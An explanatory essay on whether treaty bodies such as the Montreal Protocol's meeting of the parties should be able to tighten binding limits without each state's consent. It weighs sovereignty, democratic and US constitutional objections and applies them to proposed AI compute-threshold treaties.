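# Should treaty bodies be able to change binding limits without each state's consent? Sovereignty, legitimacy and constitutional objections

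## How an international body can change what a state owes

Most treaties set obligations that change only when the states agree again. Some treaties instead create a body, such as a meeting of the parties, a council or a technical secretariat, that can change a binding limit without a new ratification by every state. (Ratification is the formal act by which a state consents to a treaty, usually after its parliament has approved it.) The best-known example is the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, whose parties have tightened their chemical phase-outs this way since 1990. Lawyers, political theorists and governments disagree about whether such a power is lawful, democratic or compatible with sovereignty. The disagreement matters more now that treaties on artificial intelligence have been proposed, because a limit on AI development would go out of date quickly.

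### The consent rule

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the ordinary rules. Under Article 34, a treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent. Under Article 26, a state that has consented must perform the treaty in good faith. Amendments also depend on consent. The parties may amend a treaty by agreement (Article 39), but the amending agreement does not bind a party that does not join it (Article 40(4)). The original treaty still applies between a state that accepted the amendment and one that did not.

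This can leave a treaty's parties bound by different versions of it. In September 2007 the Montreal Protocol had 191 parties, of which 186 had ratified its 1990 amendment, 178 the 1992 amendment, 157 the 1997 amendment and only 132 the 1999 amendment, according to *Montreal Protocol MOP 19* (2007), the International Institute for Sustainable Development's record of that year's meeting. The later amendments had fewer ratifications partly because they had been open for less time. Still, eight years after the 1999 amendment, nearly a third of the parties were not bound by it.

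These rules are defaults. Article 40 applies "unless the treaty otherwise provides", and Article 11 lets a state express its consent by any means the parties have agreed on. A state can therefore consent once, when it joins, to a procedure that can later produce obligations it never approved individually. Treaty law counts this as consent, but it is harder to determine how much the state has consented to. It is not obvious, for example, that the United States, by ratifying the Montreal Protocol in 1988, agreed to a percentage that a meeting in Canada would set nineteen years later.

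### From ratification to majority vote

Treaties use roughly four methods of changing an obligation, and they differ in how much fresh consent each one needs.

Changing a treaty through new ratification requires the most consent from states. In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol decided to bring hydrofluorocarbons, a family of refrigerants that warm the climate, under the treaty. The text in the UK Government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) records that they used the formal amendment procedure. The new limits, in force since January 2019, therefore bind only the states that have ratified them.

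A consensus decision needs no ratification, but any government taking part can block it by objecting. In March 2004 the same parties agreed by consensus that the United States could use 8,942 metric tons of methyl bromide, a pesticide, during 2005, although the treaty by then banned its production and consumption in developed countries except for "critical uses". The parties had deadlocked over these exemptions the previous November and had to call an extraordinary meeting to settle them, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

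Under tacit acceptance, silence counts as consent. A change takes effect unless enough states object by a deadline. Some treaties add an opt-out, so a state that objects can exempt itself while the change binds everyone else. The 1946 whaling convention has such an opt-out. Norway objected in time to the 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling, so the moratorium does not bind Norway, and Norwegian ships still hunt whales.

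A majority decision that binds all parties requires the least consent from each state. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can adjust an existing control schedule by special majority if consensus fails, and the adjustment binds every party without ratification. A state that dislikes the result cannot avoid it by staying silent or objecting. It can only withdraw from the treaty, if withdrawal is allowed. Where a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties permits withdrawal only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice.

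Parliament loses its say early in this sequence. It has a say in ratification but usually not in a consensus decision, where a delegate's silence commits the country. The executive can refuse a change under every method except the last, which can bind the state over its objection.

### An adjustment from proposal to entry into force

Under Article 2(9) of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), the parties may adjust the schedules only on the basis of the expert assessments required by Article 6. The secretariat must send any proposal to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make every effort to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. The UN Secretary-General, who keeps the treaty's records as its depositary, then circulates the decision. It takes effect for all parties six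 months later, unless the decision sets another date.

The 2007 adjustment on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs) shows these steps in practice. Industry had adopted HCFCs as a less harmful temporary replacement for the substances doing most of the damage to the ozone layer. Six proposals to phase out HCFCs faster reached the September meeting in Montreal. Micronesia, Mauritania, Mauritius and the United States each submitted one, Argentina and Brazil submitted one jointly, and so did Iceland, Norway and Switzerland. Under the six-month rule, all parties should have received the proposals by mid-March.

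The treaty's technology panel recommended a faster phase-out, which Kuwait thought unrealistic given urban growth in Asia and the lack of alternatives. After an open session at the start of the week, a smaller closed group negotiated until Friday. According to IISD, the main issues were funding and the baseline from which developing countries would measure their cuts. A later baseline meant a higher starting point. The United States wanted 2008–2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009–2010 or later. Brazil and Argentina wanted the new schedule legally linked to funding. On Friday evening, the parties agreed that developing countries would get the later baseline in return for larger cuts.

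*Decision XIX/6*, published by the UN Environment Programme, sets out the terms. Industrialised countries had to be 75 percent below their baseline by 2010. Developing countries would freeze production and consumption in 2013 and then cut them by 10 percent by 2015, 35 percent by 2020 and 67.5 percent by 2025, with only a small allowance for servicing old equipment after 2030. The decision also provided that the treaty's Multilateral Fund would cover all the agreed extra costs of developing countries.

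The only practical change for the United States was that its required cut for 2010 rose from 65 to 75 percent. *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2009), the rule with which the US Environmental Protection Agency carried out the adjustment, reports that the depositary circulated it on 14 November 2007 and that it became binding on 14 May 2008. This was less than eight months after the meeting, and no state had ratified the adjustment.

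The 1997 meeting adopted adjustments and an amendment in the same week, which allows a more direct comparison. The depositary announced both on 5 December 1997, in the notice that opens *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997). The adjustments, including the phase-out of methyl bromide, took effect six months later. The amendment needed twenty ratifications and could not take effect before 1999. After that, it would bind each further state only ninety days after that state ratified it. Ten years later, it still did not bind 34 of the Protocol's parties.

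The power to adjust limits, however, covers only numbers and dates for chemicals already on the treaty's lists. Adding a chemical requires an amendment, which is why hydrofluorocarbons had to wait for ratifications. The consent rule also implies that an adjustment can tighten a schedule only for states that have accepted that schedule. HCFCs came under control through the 1992 amendment, so a party that had never ratified it had no HCFC limit to adjust. The parties have not used the power often. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments at seven meetings, five of them before 2000. The 2007 decision is good evidence that the procedure is fast, but because it came out of a compromise among the negotiators, it is weak evidence about what happens when a majority overrides a state that objects.

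### Binding on the state, binding inside the state

An adjustment that binds the United States does not automatically bind an American chemical company. Participants in the debate often confuse two questions: whether a decision binds a state toward other states, and whether courts and agencies inside that state must apply it as domestic law. Treaty law settles the first, and Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties bars a party from using its own law to justify a breach. Each country's constitution and statutes settle the second.

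Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can use its domestic law to invalidate its consent to a treaty only if giving that consent manifestly violated a rule of fundamental importance about who can conclude treaties. This test is hard to meet and concerns the original consent, so it offers little to a government that joined properly and now objects to a later decision.

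American law treats some decisions by the parties to the Montreal Protocol differently from others. In 1990 Congress provided for future adjustments by defining the Protocol, in the Clean Air Act, to include any adjustments its parties adopt. It also made the domestic schedule subject to acceleration if the treaty's schedule became faster. These provisions gave EPA a statutory basis for the 75 percent cut. The agency still had to turn the cut into allowances for particular companies, which it published on 15 December 2009, seventeen days before the deadline.

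For methyl bromide, Congress instead told EPA to follow the treaty's phase-out schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998 and to go no further. If the parties had later tightened that schedule, the United States would have been bound internationally by the stricter limit, but this instruction to EPA would not have changed. The parties' yearly consensus decisions on exemptions had even less force domestically, and the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit held that federal courts could not enforce them as law.

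So a state can have an international obligation that no one within the state has a legal duty to carry out. A treaty body's decision having no force in domestic courts does not remove the state's international obligation, and the existence of that obligation does not determine how a domestic judge should treat it.

### Delegation and the objections to it

Scholars call granting such a power international delegation. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, use the term for any case in which two or more states give an international body authority to decide or act. This includes committees that only monitor or advise. The dispute over treaty limits concerns the strong form, in which the body's decisions bind the states that created it.

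In Bradley and Kelley's account, how much authority a state gives away depends on the legal effect of the body's decisions and on how independent the body is. A Montreal Protocol adjustment binds all parties, but the body that adopts it has little independence because it consists of the parties themselves, whose delegates act on instructions from their governments. If a technical secretariat could set the same limit by itself, the legal effect would be identical, but states would be delegating much more authority. People who cite Montreal as a precedent for an expert agency tend to overlook this difference.

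Three objections recur. The constitutional objection is that a country's constitution names the institutions that may make its law, and a treaty body is not among them. The democratic objection is that people should be able to contest the rules they must live under and remove those who make them, but voters cannot remove a meeting of foreign delegates. The sovereignty objection is that a state should owe only what it has agreed to, which a one-party state can argue as readily as a democracy.

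In practice, objections about sovereignty and democracy overlap. The legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2008) describes American critics, sometimes called "New Sovereigntists", who raise both at once when they complain that international law takes power from lawmakers at home and gives it to foreign states and organisations. But the two objections call for different remedies. A right to opt out should satisfy someone who cares only about state consent, but it does much less for someone who thinks the legislature should have voted, because the executive decides whether to object. Requiring consensus also satisfies the first critic almost entirely but still leaves the decision to the executive.

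### Why a compute threshold raises the question again

Developers usually measure the computation used to train an AI model in floating-point operations, or FLOP, and a compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a rule applies to a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a draft treaty under which states would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>. A fixed threshold permits stronger systems every year, because better algorithms and data let developers get more capability out of the same amount of computation. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability halves annually. After three years, a developer who stayed just under the 10<sup>24</sup>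 limit could build what used to take 8 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, about twice the figure that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. The Montreal procedure requires six months' notice before the meeting and six months' delay after it, by which time the limit would allow the equivalent of twice as much computation. Waiting eight years for ratifications, which still left the 1999 ozone amendment short of 59 parties, would raise that to 256 times as much. Yet the limit would also determine which companies and countries may build the most powerful AI systems, and few governments will want to let others change it for them.

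## The case for letting a treaty body act without fresh consent

When a government keeps a veto over changes to a limit, every other government keeps one too. Scholars who want to loosen the consent rule begin with the drawbacks of those vetoes.

### What a veto costs

In *Against Consent*, Guzman (2012) describes a state whose factories pollute its neighbour. Suppose stricter controls would cost the polluting state 60 and save the neighbour 100 (the figures are illustrative and not his). Together they would be 40 better off, but the polluter would lose, so it refuses. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, and a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose. Under a consent rule, states can adopt only Pareto improvements, but Guzman argues that the best answers to the largest problems, such as climate change, will sometimes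 leave a few countries worse off.

The neighbour could pay the polluter 70 to accept the controls, and both would come out ahead. Governments do strike such bargains. Developing countries resisted stronger international patent and copyright rules until richer countries linked them to trade access in the talks that created the World Trade Organization (WTO). Guzman admits another reading, in which the rich countries made the rules a condition of membership and left the others no real choice. But bargains get harder to strike as more states take part. Twenty-three states negotiated the WTO's predecessor after the Second World War. By 2012 the WTO had 153 members, and the round of talks they had opened in 2001 had still not produced an agreement. A state may also refuse a deal that would benefit it in order to get better terms.

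Helfer (2007), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, focuses more on states that never join. A state can negotiate a treaty, vote for it and then decline to ratify. If the treaty protects something everyone shares, such as the ozone layer, that state benefits while others pay. Helfer calls the result a "participation deficit". When a decision to tighten a limit automatically binds every member, no member can benefit from the new limit without being bound by it, but states outside the treaty still can.

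A single holdout can block everyone else less often than the popular version of this argument claims. Under the ordinary amendment rule, the other parties can go ahead without it. It can stop them only if they decide by consensus, or if they refuse to move without it because it is a large producer or would take their business. The harm a holdout does by staying out depends on the problem the treaty addresses. On Helfer's analysis, pollution cuts add up, so a small absentee does limited damage, but efforts to deny terrorists a haven depend on the weakest participant, so a single absentee can undermine much of what the others do.

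Guzman's argument also has a gap, because under majority rule each state's vote counts equally, however much that state gains or loses. If six states gain 1 each and five lose 10 each, the proposal passes and the group ends up 44 worse off. Guzman accepts that relaxing the consent rule would let some harmful changes through, but he still thinks the present balance is wrong. He points out that almost nobody would want a national parliament to require unanimity, because it would give small groups too much power and freeze existing law.

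Guzman proposes a milder remedy than his title suggests. He writes that "international law has too much consent", and he thinks a body able to overrule some states would produce better policy. But he considers such proposals close to utopian, because states will not agree to them. He would settle for international organisations issuing more non-binding standards, with governments and scholars pressing reluctant states to follow them. His paper is therefore a poor authority for giving a treaty body binding powers, although it is a good one for the claim that international law relies too much on consent.

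Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, describes how critics of the consent requirement argued in the 1990s mostly in moral terms, from human rights or the values of an international community. Since about 2000 they have argued from effectiveness, saying that a legal order that protects each state's freedom cannot supply the public goods an interdependent world needs. Krisch has some sympathy for this argument but calls it "one-sided" because it leaves out the question of who should decide.

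He also thinks consent requirements protect equality between states only formally. Competition law, one of his examples, supports this. Governments have never agreed on a global antitrust treaty, but since 1945 American courts have applied US antitrust law to foreign conduct that affects the American market, and the European Union has moved in the same direction. A small country that withholds consent from an international rule can therefore end up subject to a foreign rule it had no part in writing.

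### When the limit stands still

States often have to negotiate environmental treaties before they know how serious the harm is or which remedy will work. They may choose the wrong target if they act early, or act too late if they wait for the science. Helfer describes the usual compromise as a modest first treaty that many states will join, followed by tighter limits as knowledge improves. If every tightening needs each member's consent, the limits fall behind the science, which can change much faster than parliaments ratify amendments.

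When technology changes, keeping a numerical limit fixed changes the limit's effect, so it isn't the neutral outcome that defenders of the consent rule tend to assume. A state that joined to get a certain amount of protection may get less of it each year, and it never consented to that loss either.

One answer is to write a schedule of falling limits into the treaty and have states ratify it once. This works for changes that negotiators can predict. The 1987 Montreal Protocol included such a schedule, which required industrialised countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that did most of the damage to the ozone layer, by the end of the 1990s. CFCs stay in the air for decades, so their concentration would have kept rising even after that cut. The parties replaced the schedule within three years.

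### What the ozone adjustments achieved

The table gives the main change made at each of the seven meetings that adjusted the schedules. The latest was held in Quito in November 2018, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). The dates for the 1990s apply to industrialised countries.

| Meeting | Main change |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | CFCs: from a 50 percent cut to a phase-out by 2000. Halons, used in fire extinguishers: from a freeze to a phase-out by 2000 |
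| Copenhagen, 1992 | CFC phase-out moved from 2000 to 1996, halon phase-out from 2000 to 1994 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Methyl bromide: from a freeze to a phase-out by 2010 |
| Montreal, 1997 | Methyl bromide phase-out moved from 2010 to 2005 |
| Beijing, 1999 | Tighter caps on what industrialised countries could still produce to supply developing ones |
| Montreal, 2007 | HCFC phase-out in developing countries moved from 2040 to 2030 |
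| Quito, 2018 | A few more uses allowed for the small remaining HCFC allowance |

The Quito decision loosened the rules slightly, so a power to adjust is not always a power to tighten.

The treaty as a whole has worked. The Institute for Governance and Sustainable Development, an environmental group that supports it, says it has phased out nearly 100 percent of about 100 ozone-depleting substances. IGSD's *Montreal Protocol’s Kigali Amendment 10th Anniversary* (2026) also gives 2066 as the date by which the ozone layer should recover, which is the projection for Antarctica, where the damage is worst.

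It is harder to say how much of this the adjustment power achieved. The amendments, which did need ratification, brought in many of the chemicals. Helfer notes that the companies making most of the world's ozone-depleting chemicals had also developed affordable substitutes, which made tighter limits much easier to accept. He reports that every adjustment up to the time he wrote had passed by consensus, and he thinks the procedure mainly moved states sooner to a position they would have reached anyway. That may understate its effect, because a delegate who knows that a two-thirds majority can overrule him has a reason to settle, and we cannot tell from a record of unanimous decisions how often that happened. Still, as Helfer says, nobody had yet tested these procedures on parties who were fundamentally divided.

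### Kigali and the slow route

The Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons shows how long ratification can take. The parties adopted it on 15 October 2016, and it entered into force on 1 January 2019. The US Senate did not consent until 21 September 2022, almost six years after adoption. UNEP's *Decision XXXV/25* (2023) lists 155 ratifications in October 2023, and its *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) lists 169 two years later. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* records three more by 19 December 2025. That brings the total to 172, so nine years after adoption, 26 of the Protocol's 198 parties had still not accepted the limits.

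Comparing this with the eight months the 2007 adjustment took is a little unfair to ratification, because Kigali added new chemicals and the adjustment only changed dates. Helfer finds the same division across environmental treaties generally, with states requiring ratification for major new commitments and allowing changes without it, if at all, for finer revisions.

Some action went ahead despite slow ratification. Congress ordered cuts in hydrofluorocarbons in December 2020, more than a year and a half before the Senate voted on the amendment.

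### Consent given in advance

A defender of the Montreal procedure can try to avoid the dispute by arguing that every party consented to the procedure when it ratified the treaty. Helfer quotes a version of this argument from Hathaway, who does not necessarily endorse it: a state that joins must realise that the process will alter its obligations over time.

Helfer himself rejects the argument. He cites the jurist Christian Tomuschat, who called advance consent to majority amendments "a pure legal fiction" because a state that accepts a voting procedure has not accepted the substance of every future result. Helfer's own, more practical objection is that states can still disobey after they join, and a government finds it more burdensome to follow a rule it never approved, even if it once endorsed the procedure.

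Guzman also uses the word "fiction", but about customary international law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do. Some lawyers argue that states have consented to the way custom forms. Guzman answers that no state ever did so explicitly, that a few European states developed the rules, and that no state can withdraw from them. These objections have much less force against a treaty with a written change clause, since each party ratified the clause and can usually leave the treaty. The remaining question is how much that consent covers.

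A sensible test of consent is whether the government could have worked out the worst result when it signed. In 1988 American officials could not know when the parties would ban CFCs, but they could see which chemicals were on the list, that experts had to assess the evidence first, and that the parties could at most ban those chemicals. They could therefore estimate what a ban would cost. A borrower who takes a variable-rate loan with a ceiling consents to the resulting rate in much the same way.

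Consent to the charter of the International Monetary Fund is far less specific. Helfer notes that certain amendments to the charter bind every member once three-fifths of the members, holding 85 percent of the votes, approve them. It is hard to see how a government could have estimated in advance what those amendments would require of it. A clause allowing a treaty body to lower a compute threshold would have the same defect unless the treaty also set a floor, because a low enough threshold would cover ordinary computing.

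One argument is that a state that can withdraw but stays has accepted the treaty body's decisions, even those its original consent did not cover. Helfer doubts that a right to withdraw can stand in for consent in this way. A state that leaves gives up the other benefits of membership, damages its reputation and may face pressure from stronger states, and it remains responsible for earlier breaches. He finds it hard to imagine a country leaving the WTO over one unfavourable ruling.

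Timing is also a problem under the Montreal Protocol, because withdrawal takes effect a year after notice, while an adjustment usually takes effect six months after the depositary circulates the decision. A state that gave notice on the day of circulation would still spend about six months bound by a limit it had rejected.

The larger problem is that the holdout argument conflicts with the argument from advance consent. The Protocol discourages holdouts by banning trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside it, which makes staying out expensive. But the more expensive it is to be outside, the less a state's continued membership shows that it consents. Easy exit would make membership better evidence of consent, but it would also let reluctant states escape. The two arguments are most compatible when a state is joining and does not yet know which votes it will lose. It can then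 reasonably judge that, over many decisions, it will gain more from limits on others than it will lose from limits on itself.

A state that judges wrongly may stay in and break the rule, which Helfer considers the most likely response from a government determined to avoid an unwanted decision. He points to the countries of the former Soviet Union, which could not make the cuts the Montreal Protocol required in the early 1990s. Helfer quotes the economist Scott Barrett, according to whom withdrawal would have left them worse off and the other parties refused to renegotiate, so non-compliance may have seemed the easiest option. Guzman is less troubled by such cases. He argues that states also break rules they have expressly accepted, and that a rule states often break can still do good, as the ban on war crimes does if it makes them less frequent. His answer is fair where every bit of compliance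 helps, but weak where a single violation could cause the harm the treaty was meant to prevent.

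## The American constitutional objection

International law determines whether a state has consented in advance to a treaty body's decisions. American lawyers also ask whether the US Constitution lets the president and the Senate give that consent. Article I gives all federal legislative power to Congress, and Article II lets the president make treaties only if two-thirds of the senators present agree.

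Critics of international delegation argue from these two provisions that if a meeting of the parties lowers a limit and the new number binds American companies as law, the meeting has either made federal law, which only Congress may do, or amended a treaty without the Senate's vote. With all 100 senators present, 34 can block an amendment, but the Senate does not vote on an adjustment.

Defenders answer both halves of the objection. The nondelegation doctrine allows Congress to leave decisions to others if it gives them an "intelligible principle" to follow, and a treaty that lists the chemicals and requires expert assessments arguably does that. They also point out that the Senate approved the adjustment clause when it approved the rest of the Montreal Protocol in 1988. No American court has ruled on whether these answers are good enough, although one came close in a 2006 lawsuit over a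 pesticide.

### The methyl bromide case

Growers inject methyl bromide into soil before planting. In May 2002 EPA invited them to apply for critical-use exemptions from the 2005 ban. In February 2003 the United States asked the other parties for about 10,000 metric tons, covering sixteen uses.

In March 2004 the parties allowed 8,942 tons. Companies could newly produce or import up to 7,659 tons, and the other 1,283 had to come from stocks they already held. The parties also told each government to apply criteria that the parties had adopted in 1997. Under these, a government was to permit new production only if existing stocks could not meet the need, and only after taking every feasible step to reduce use.

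EPA's rule of December 2004 allowed the full 7,659 tons of new production. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued, arguing that EPA should have subtracted the existing stockpile, which seems to have been at least as large as the whole allocation for 2005. It also objected that EPA let non-critical users draw on the stockpile and never checked whether 8,942 tons was the feasible minimum. NRDC's expert expected the new production to cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 non-fatal skin cancers. EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed tonnages and that the rest of the parties' text was "hortatory", meaning non-binding encouragement.

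The United States Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit first dismissed the case because it considered the risk to NRDC's members trivial. On rehearing, it looked at lifetime risk, inferred that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop cancer because of the rule, and went on to the merits. By then the judges had asked both sides to brief the more basic question of whether a federal court could enforce the parties' decisions at all.

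Judge Randolph, writing for the court, held that it could not. If the decisions were law, he reasoned, Congress had either delegated lawmaking to an international body or authorised treaty amendments without the president's signature or the Senate's consent. Courts try to avoid reading a statute in a way that raises serious constitutional doubt, so he read the Clean Air Act and the Protocol as creating an "ongoing international political commitment" rather than delegating lawmaking power to annual meetings.

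Randolph supported this reading with contract law. The Protocol allows critical uses but does not specify the quantities or conditions, so the parties had only promised to settle those later. He called this an "agreement to agree", which courts usually refuse to enforce. NRDC could not argue that the decisions merely interpreted the treaty, because the treaty had no text on these details. He also pointed to the parties' behaviour. They met again after EPA's rule had taken effect and neither criticised the United States nor used the treaty's procedure for non-compliance.

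Randolph illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France agree to save fossil fuel. Their representatives later agree on a maximum speed of 45 miles per hour. He wrote that nobody would think the representatives had changed American law.

The example is of limited help because no statute in it mentions the treaty. In the real case, Congress had let EPA grant exemptions only if they were consistent with the Protocol, which banned everything the parties had not permitted. If EPA had allowed 12,000 tons, a judge could have struck down the excess by enforcing the ban itself, which Congress had made part of American law, and treating the parties' decision simply as evidence of how much they had permitted. The court did not have to consider this because EPA had stayed within the tonnages. The parties' decisions still matter in practice, since a critical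 use needs both their authorisation and an EPA rule, according to EPA's guidance page, *Methyl Bromide*.

### How narrow the ruling was

The court held that consensus decisions reached after ratification are not "law" within the meaning of the Clean Air Act and that federal courts cannot enforce them. It did not decide whether Congress could make such decisions law, but Randolph wrote that they are not the law of the land "without congressional action", which suggests that Congress could. He used the constitutional argument as a reason to prefer one reading of the statute and did not rule on it.

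Judge Edwards wrote separately to keep the ruling narrow, and his opinion does not discuss the nondelegation doctrine. He agreed that nothing in the Protocol suggested that the decisions bound American courts, and that the decisions did not interpret any ambiguous term. He objected to Randolph's use of a 1988 precedent on rulings of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), because he thought that case left open whether a country that agrees to abide by a tribunal's judgments must give them effect at home. Edwards contrasted NRDC's claim with a 1975 case in which another appeals court had used a later agreement among airlines to interpret an unclear phrase in an aviation treaty. Under his approach, a treaty body's decision that clarifies an ambiguous limit might carry weight with an American judge.

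The case also did not test the procedure for changing binding limits, because NRDC and EPA agreed that the parties' decisions were not adjustments. Adjustments have a clear basis in the treaty text, and Congress had provided for them by name. People who cite the case as proof that the United States cannot accept the Montreal procedure therefore claim too much.

### Moving and frozen incorporation

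A statute can adopt an outside text together with any later changes (moving incorporation) or only as it stood on a particular date (frozen incorporation). Congress has used both for the Montreal Protocol.

The Clean Air Act's general definition of the Montreal Protocol changes with the treaty, since it includes "adjustments adopted by Parties thereto and amendments that have entered into force" (U.S. Code, 2021). The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, says EPA must update its schedules when the parties modify theirs. Congress thus gave domestic effect in 1990 to limits that the parties had not yet set.

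Read literally, the definition also covers amendments that have entered into force but that the United States has not ratified. Ratifications by other countries could then change an American statute before the Senate had voted. A court would probably avoid that result by reading the definition to cover only amendments in force for the United States.

The methyl bromide clause in the U.S. Code adopts the treaty schedule as it stood on 21 October 1998. That is the date of the statute itself, as EPA (2003) recorded in a later rule on exemptions for quarantine treatments. Congress could read the schedule before adopting it, so the clause has the same effect as if Congress had copied out the dates, and it raises no delegation problem.

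Frozen incorporation, in which a statute adopts treaty limits as they stand on a fixed date, is slow. Congress took thirteen months to act on the 1997 methyl bromide deadline, and any stricter deadline would have needed another statute. Moving incorporation, in which the statute also adopts later changes, needs no new vote but is much more exposed to the constitutional objection. When the treaty schedule changes, EPA has to hold a rulemaking, but its duty to follow the parties leaves it little room to reject the new number. No court has decided whether that duty gives the parties too much power.

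### Medellín and the scholarly dispute

The question Edwards wanted to leave open reached the Supreme Court two years later. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas, had not been told of his right to contact his consulate, although a treaty required the authorities to tell him. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had to review his conviction and sentence and those of fifty other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, and Texas refused.

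In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled six to three for Texas. The justices accepted that the ICJ judgment bound the United States internationally, but most of them held that the relevant treaties were not self-executing, so courts could not apply them as domestic law without a statute. Chief Justice Roberts read the UN Charter's provision that each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ judgments as a promise of future action by the political branches. He also held that the president could not turn the judgment into domestic law on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August, which put the United States in breach.

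A president who supports a new treaty limit therefore cannot make it binding on American companies by announcing that the United States will comply. But *Medellín* rested on the wording of particular treaties, and the Court expressly left open the possibility that a treaty could give an international judgment domestic force. If the Senate approved a treaty stating that a council's limits apply directly in national courts, judges would have to face the constitutional question that Randolph avoided.

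In *The Delegation of Federal Power to International Organizations* (2000), Julian Ku worried that international officials could exercise federal power without answering to the president, Congress or American voters. Edward Swaine replied to this kind of concern in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004). He argued that the Constitution divides power to prevent anyone from accumulating too much of it, and that international delegation can disperse national power further. His argument works better for a body of many states than for one that a few governments or a small secretariat controls. It also offers little to a company that wants to know which elected official it can hold responsible.

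Curtis Bradley's *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003) proposed avoiding the dispute by having courts presume that decisions of international institutions have no direct domestic force. Congress or an agency would then decide whether to carry them out. The 2006 ruling and *Medellín* both reached similar results, although neither adopted his presumption as a constitutional rule.

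Bradley's solution deals with the lawmaking half of the dilemma better than the treaty half. If no American has to obey an adjustment until Congress or an agency acts, the treaty body has not made domestic law. But Article II gives the Senate a role in deciding what the country commits to internationally, and a binding adjustment changes those commitments whether or not a judge can enforce it. Randolph avoided this difficulty by calling the critical-use decisions political. That label is implausible for an adjustment under Article 2(9), so its defenders have to rely on the Senate's approval of the clause in 1988. Like a state's advance consent, that approval is most convincing as a justification where the clause limits what the parties can later decide.

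### How the Senate protects its vote

The Senate can attach conditions when it consents to a treaty. It often declares that a treaty is not self-executing, as it did in 1992 for the main articles of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It can also control how the executive behaves in a treaty body. The best example is its April 1997 resolution approving the Chemical Weapons Convention, which passed 74 to 26.

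Under that convention's unusual amendment rule, a majority of all parties must vote for an amendment and none may vote against it. The amendment binds all parties once every state that voted for it has ratified it. A state that abstained or stayed away could therefore be bound by an amendment that its parliament had never seen.

The Senate closed this gap with a condition on amendments, so the executive can no longer bypass the Senate by abstaining. An American representative must attend every amendment conference and vote either yes or no, and the president must submit to the Senate any amendment the conference adopts. A no vote defeats the amendment, and after a yes vote it cannot take effect until the United States ratifies it, which requires the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting.

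The condition works only because a single negative vote defeats an amendment. If a two-thirds majority could bind everyone, the American representative could vote no as instructed and the United States would still be bound, because a condition that instructs the president does not take away powers that the treaty gives to other countries. The Senate would then have to insist on a different voting rule or an opt-out before consenting to the treaty.

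The Senate also left room for technical change, because its condition covers only amendments adopted at an amendment conference. The convention has a simplified procedure for technical and administrative changes to its annexes, which include the lists of controlled chemicals, and these changes bind all parties without ratification. In 2019 the parties used this procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to the most restricted list, and the United States was one of the states that proposed the addition. Senators who guard the treaty power closely have accepted that an international body may update a list, at least where other rules already limit what the update can do.

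### Nondelegation after 2025

A court that wanted to strike down a statute whose limits change with a treaty body's decisions would probably turn to the nondelegation doctrine, under which the Supreme Court has invalidated only two statutes, both in 1935. In 2019 four justices showed interest in reviving the doctrine, but the *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on the next major case, *FCC v. Consumers’ Research* (2025), calls 2025 "another bad year for nondelegation".

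*Federal Communications Commission et al. v. Consumers' Research et al* (2025) concerned a fund that supports telecommunications service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress requires telecommunications carriers to pay into the fund, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate every quarter, using projections from a private non-profit company. In early 2022 the rate was 25.2 percent of the relevant revenue. The challengers argued that Congress had given its taxing power to the FCC, which had then passed it to the company. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three.

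Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that Congress must make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the power it gives, but need not set a numerical limit. She pointed out that a statute letting the FCC collect up to $5 trillion would satisfy the challengers' demand for such a limit while giving almost no guidance. Congress must also give more guidance for broader powers, such as one that affects the whole economy, than for narrow technical ones.

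Kagan also approved a clause that described the subsidised service as "evolving". If Congress had fixed the service as a landline in every home, she wrote, the programme would have become obsolete long ago. The FCC could update the definition of the service because it still had to apply the same statutory tests of whether a service was essential, affordable and widely used. Congress could treat a compute threshold in much the same way, by requiring an agency to keep the number in line with a stated level of capability.

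Her discussion of the private company is the most relevant to treaty bodies. An agency may take advice from outsiders if their recommendations cannot take effect without its approval, even if it nearly always approves them. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a statute that let some coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a system in which coal boards proposed prices and an agency decided. By analogy, letting a treaty body propose a threshold for an American agency to accept or reject is fairly safe from constitutional challenge. An agency that must adopt whatever threshold the body chooses seems only to pass on the body's decision. The analogy is imperfect, however, because a meeting of governments is not a private competitor.

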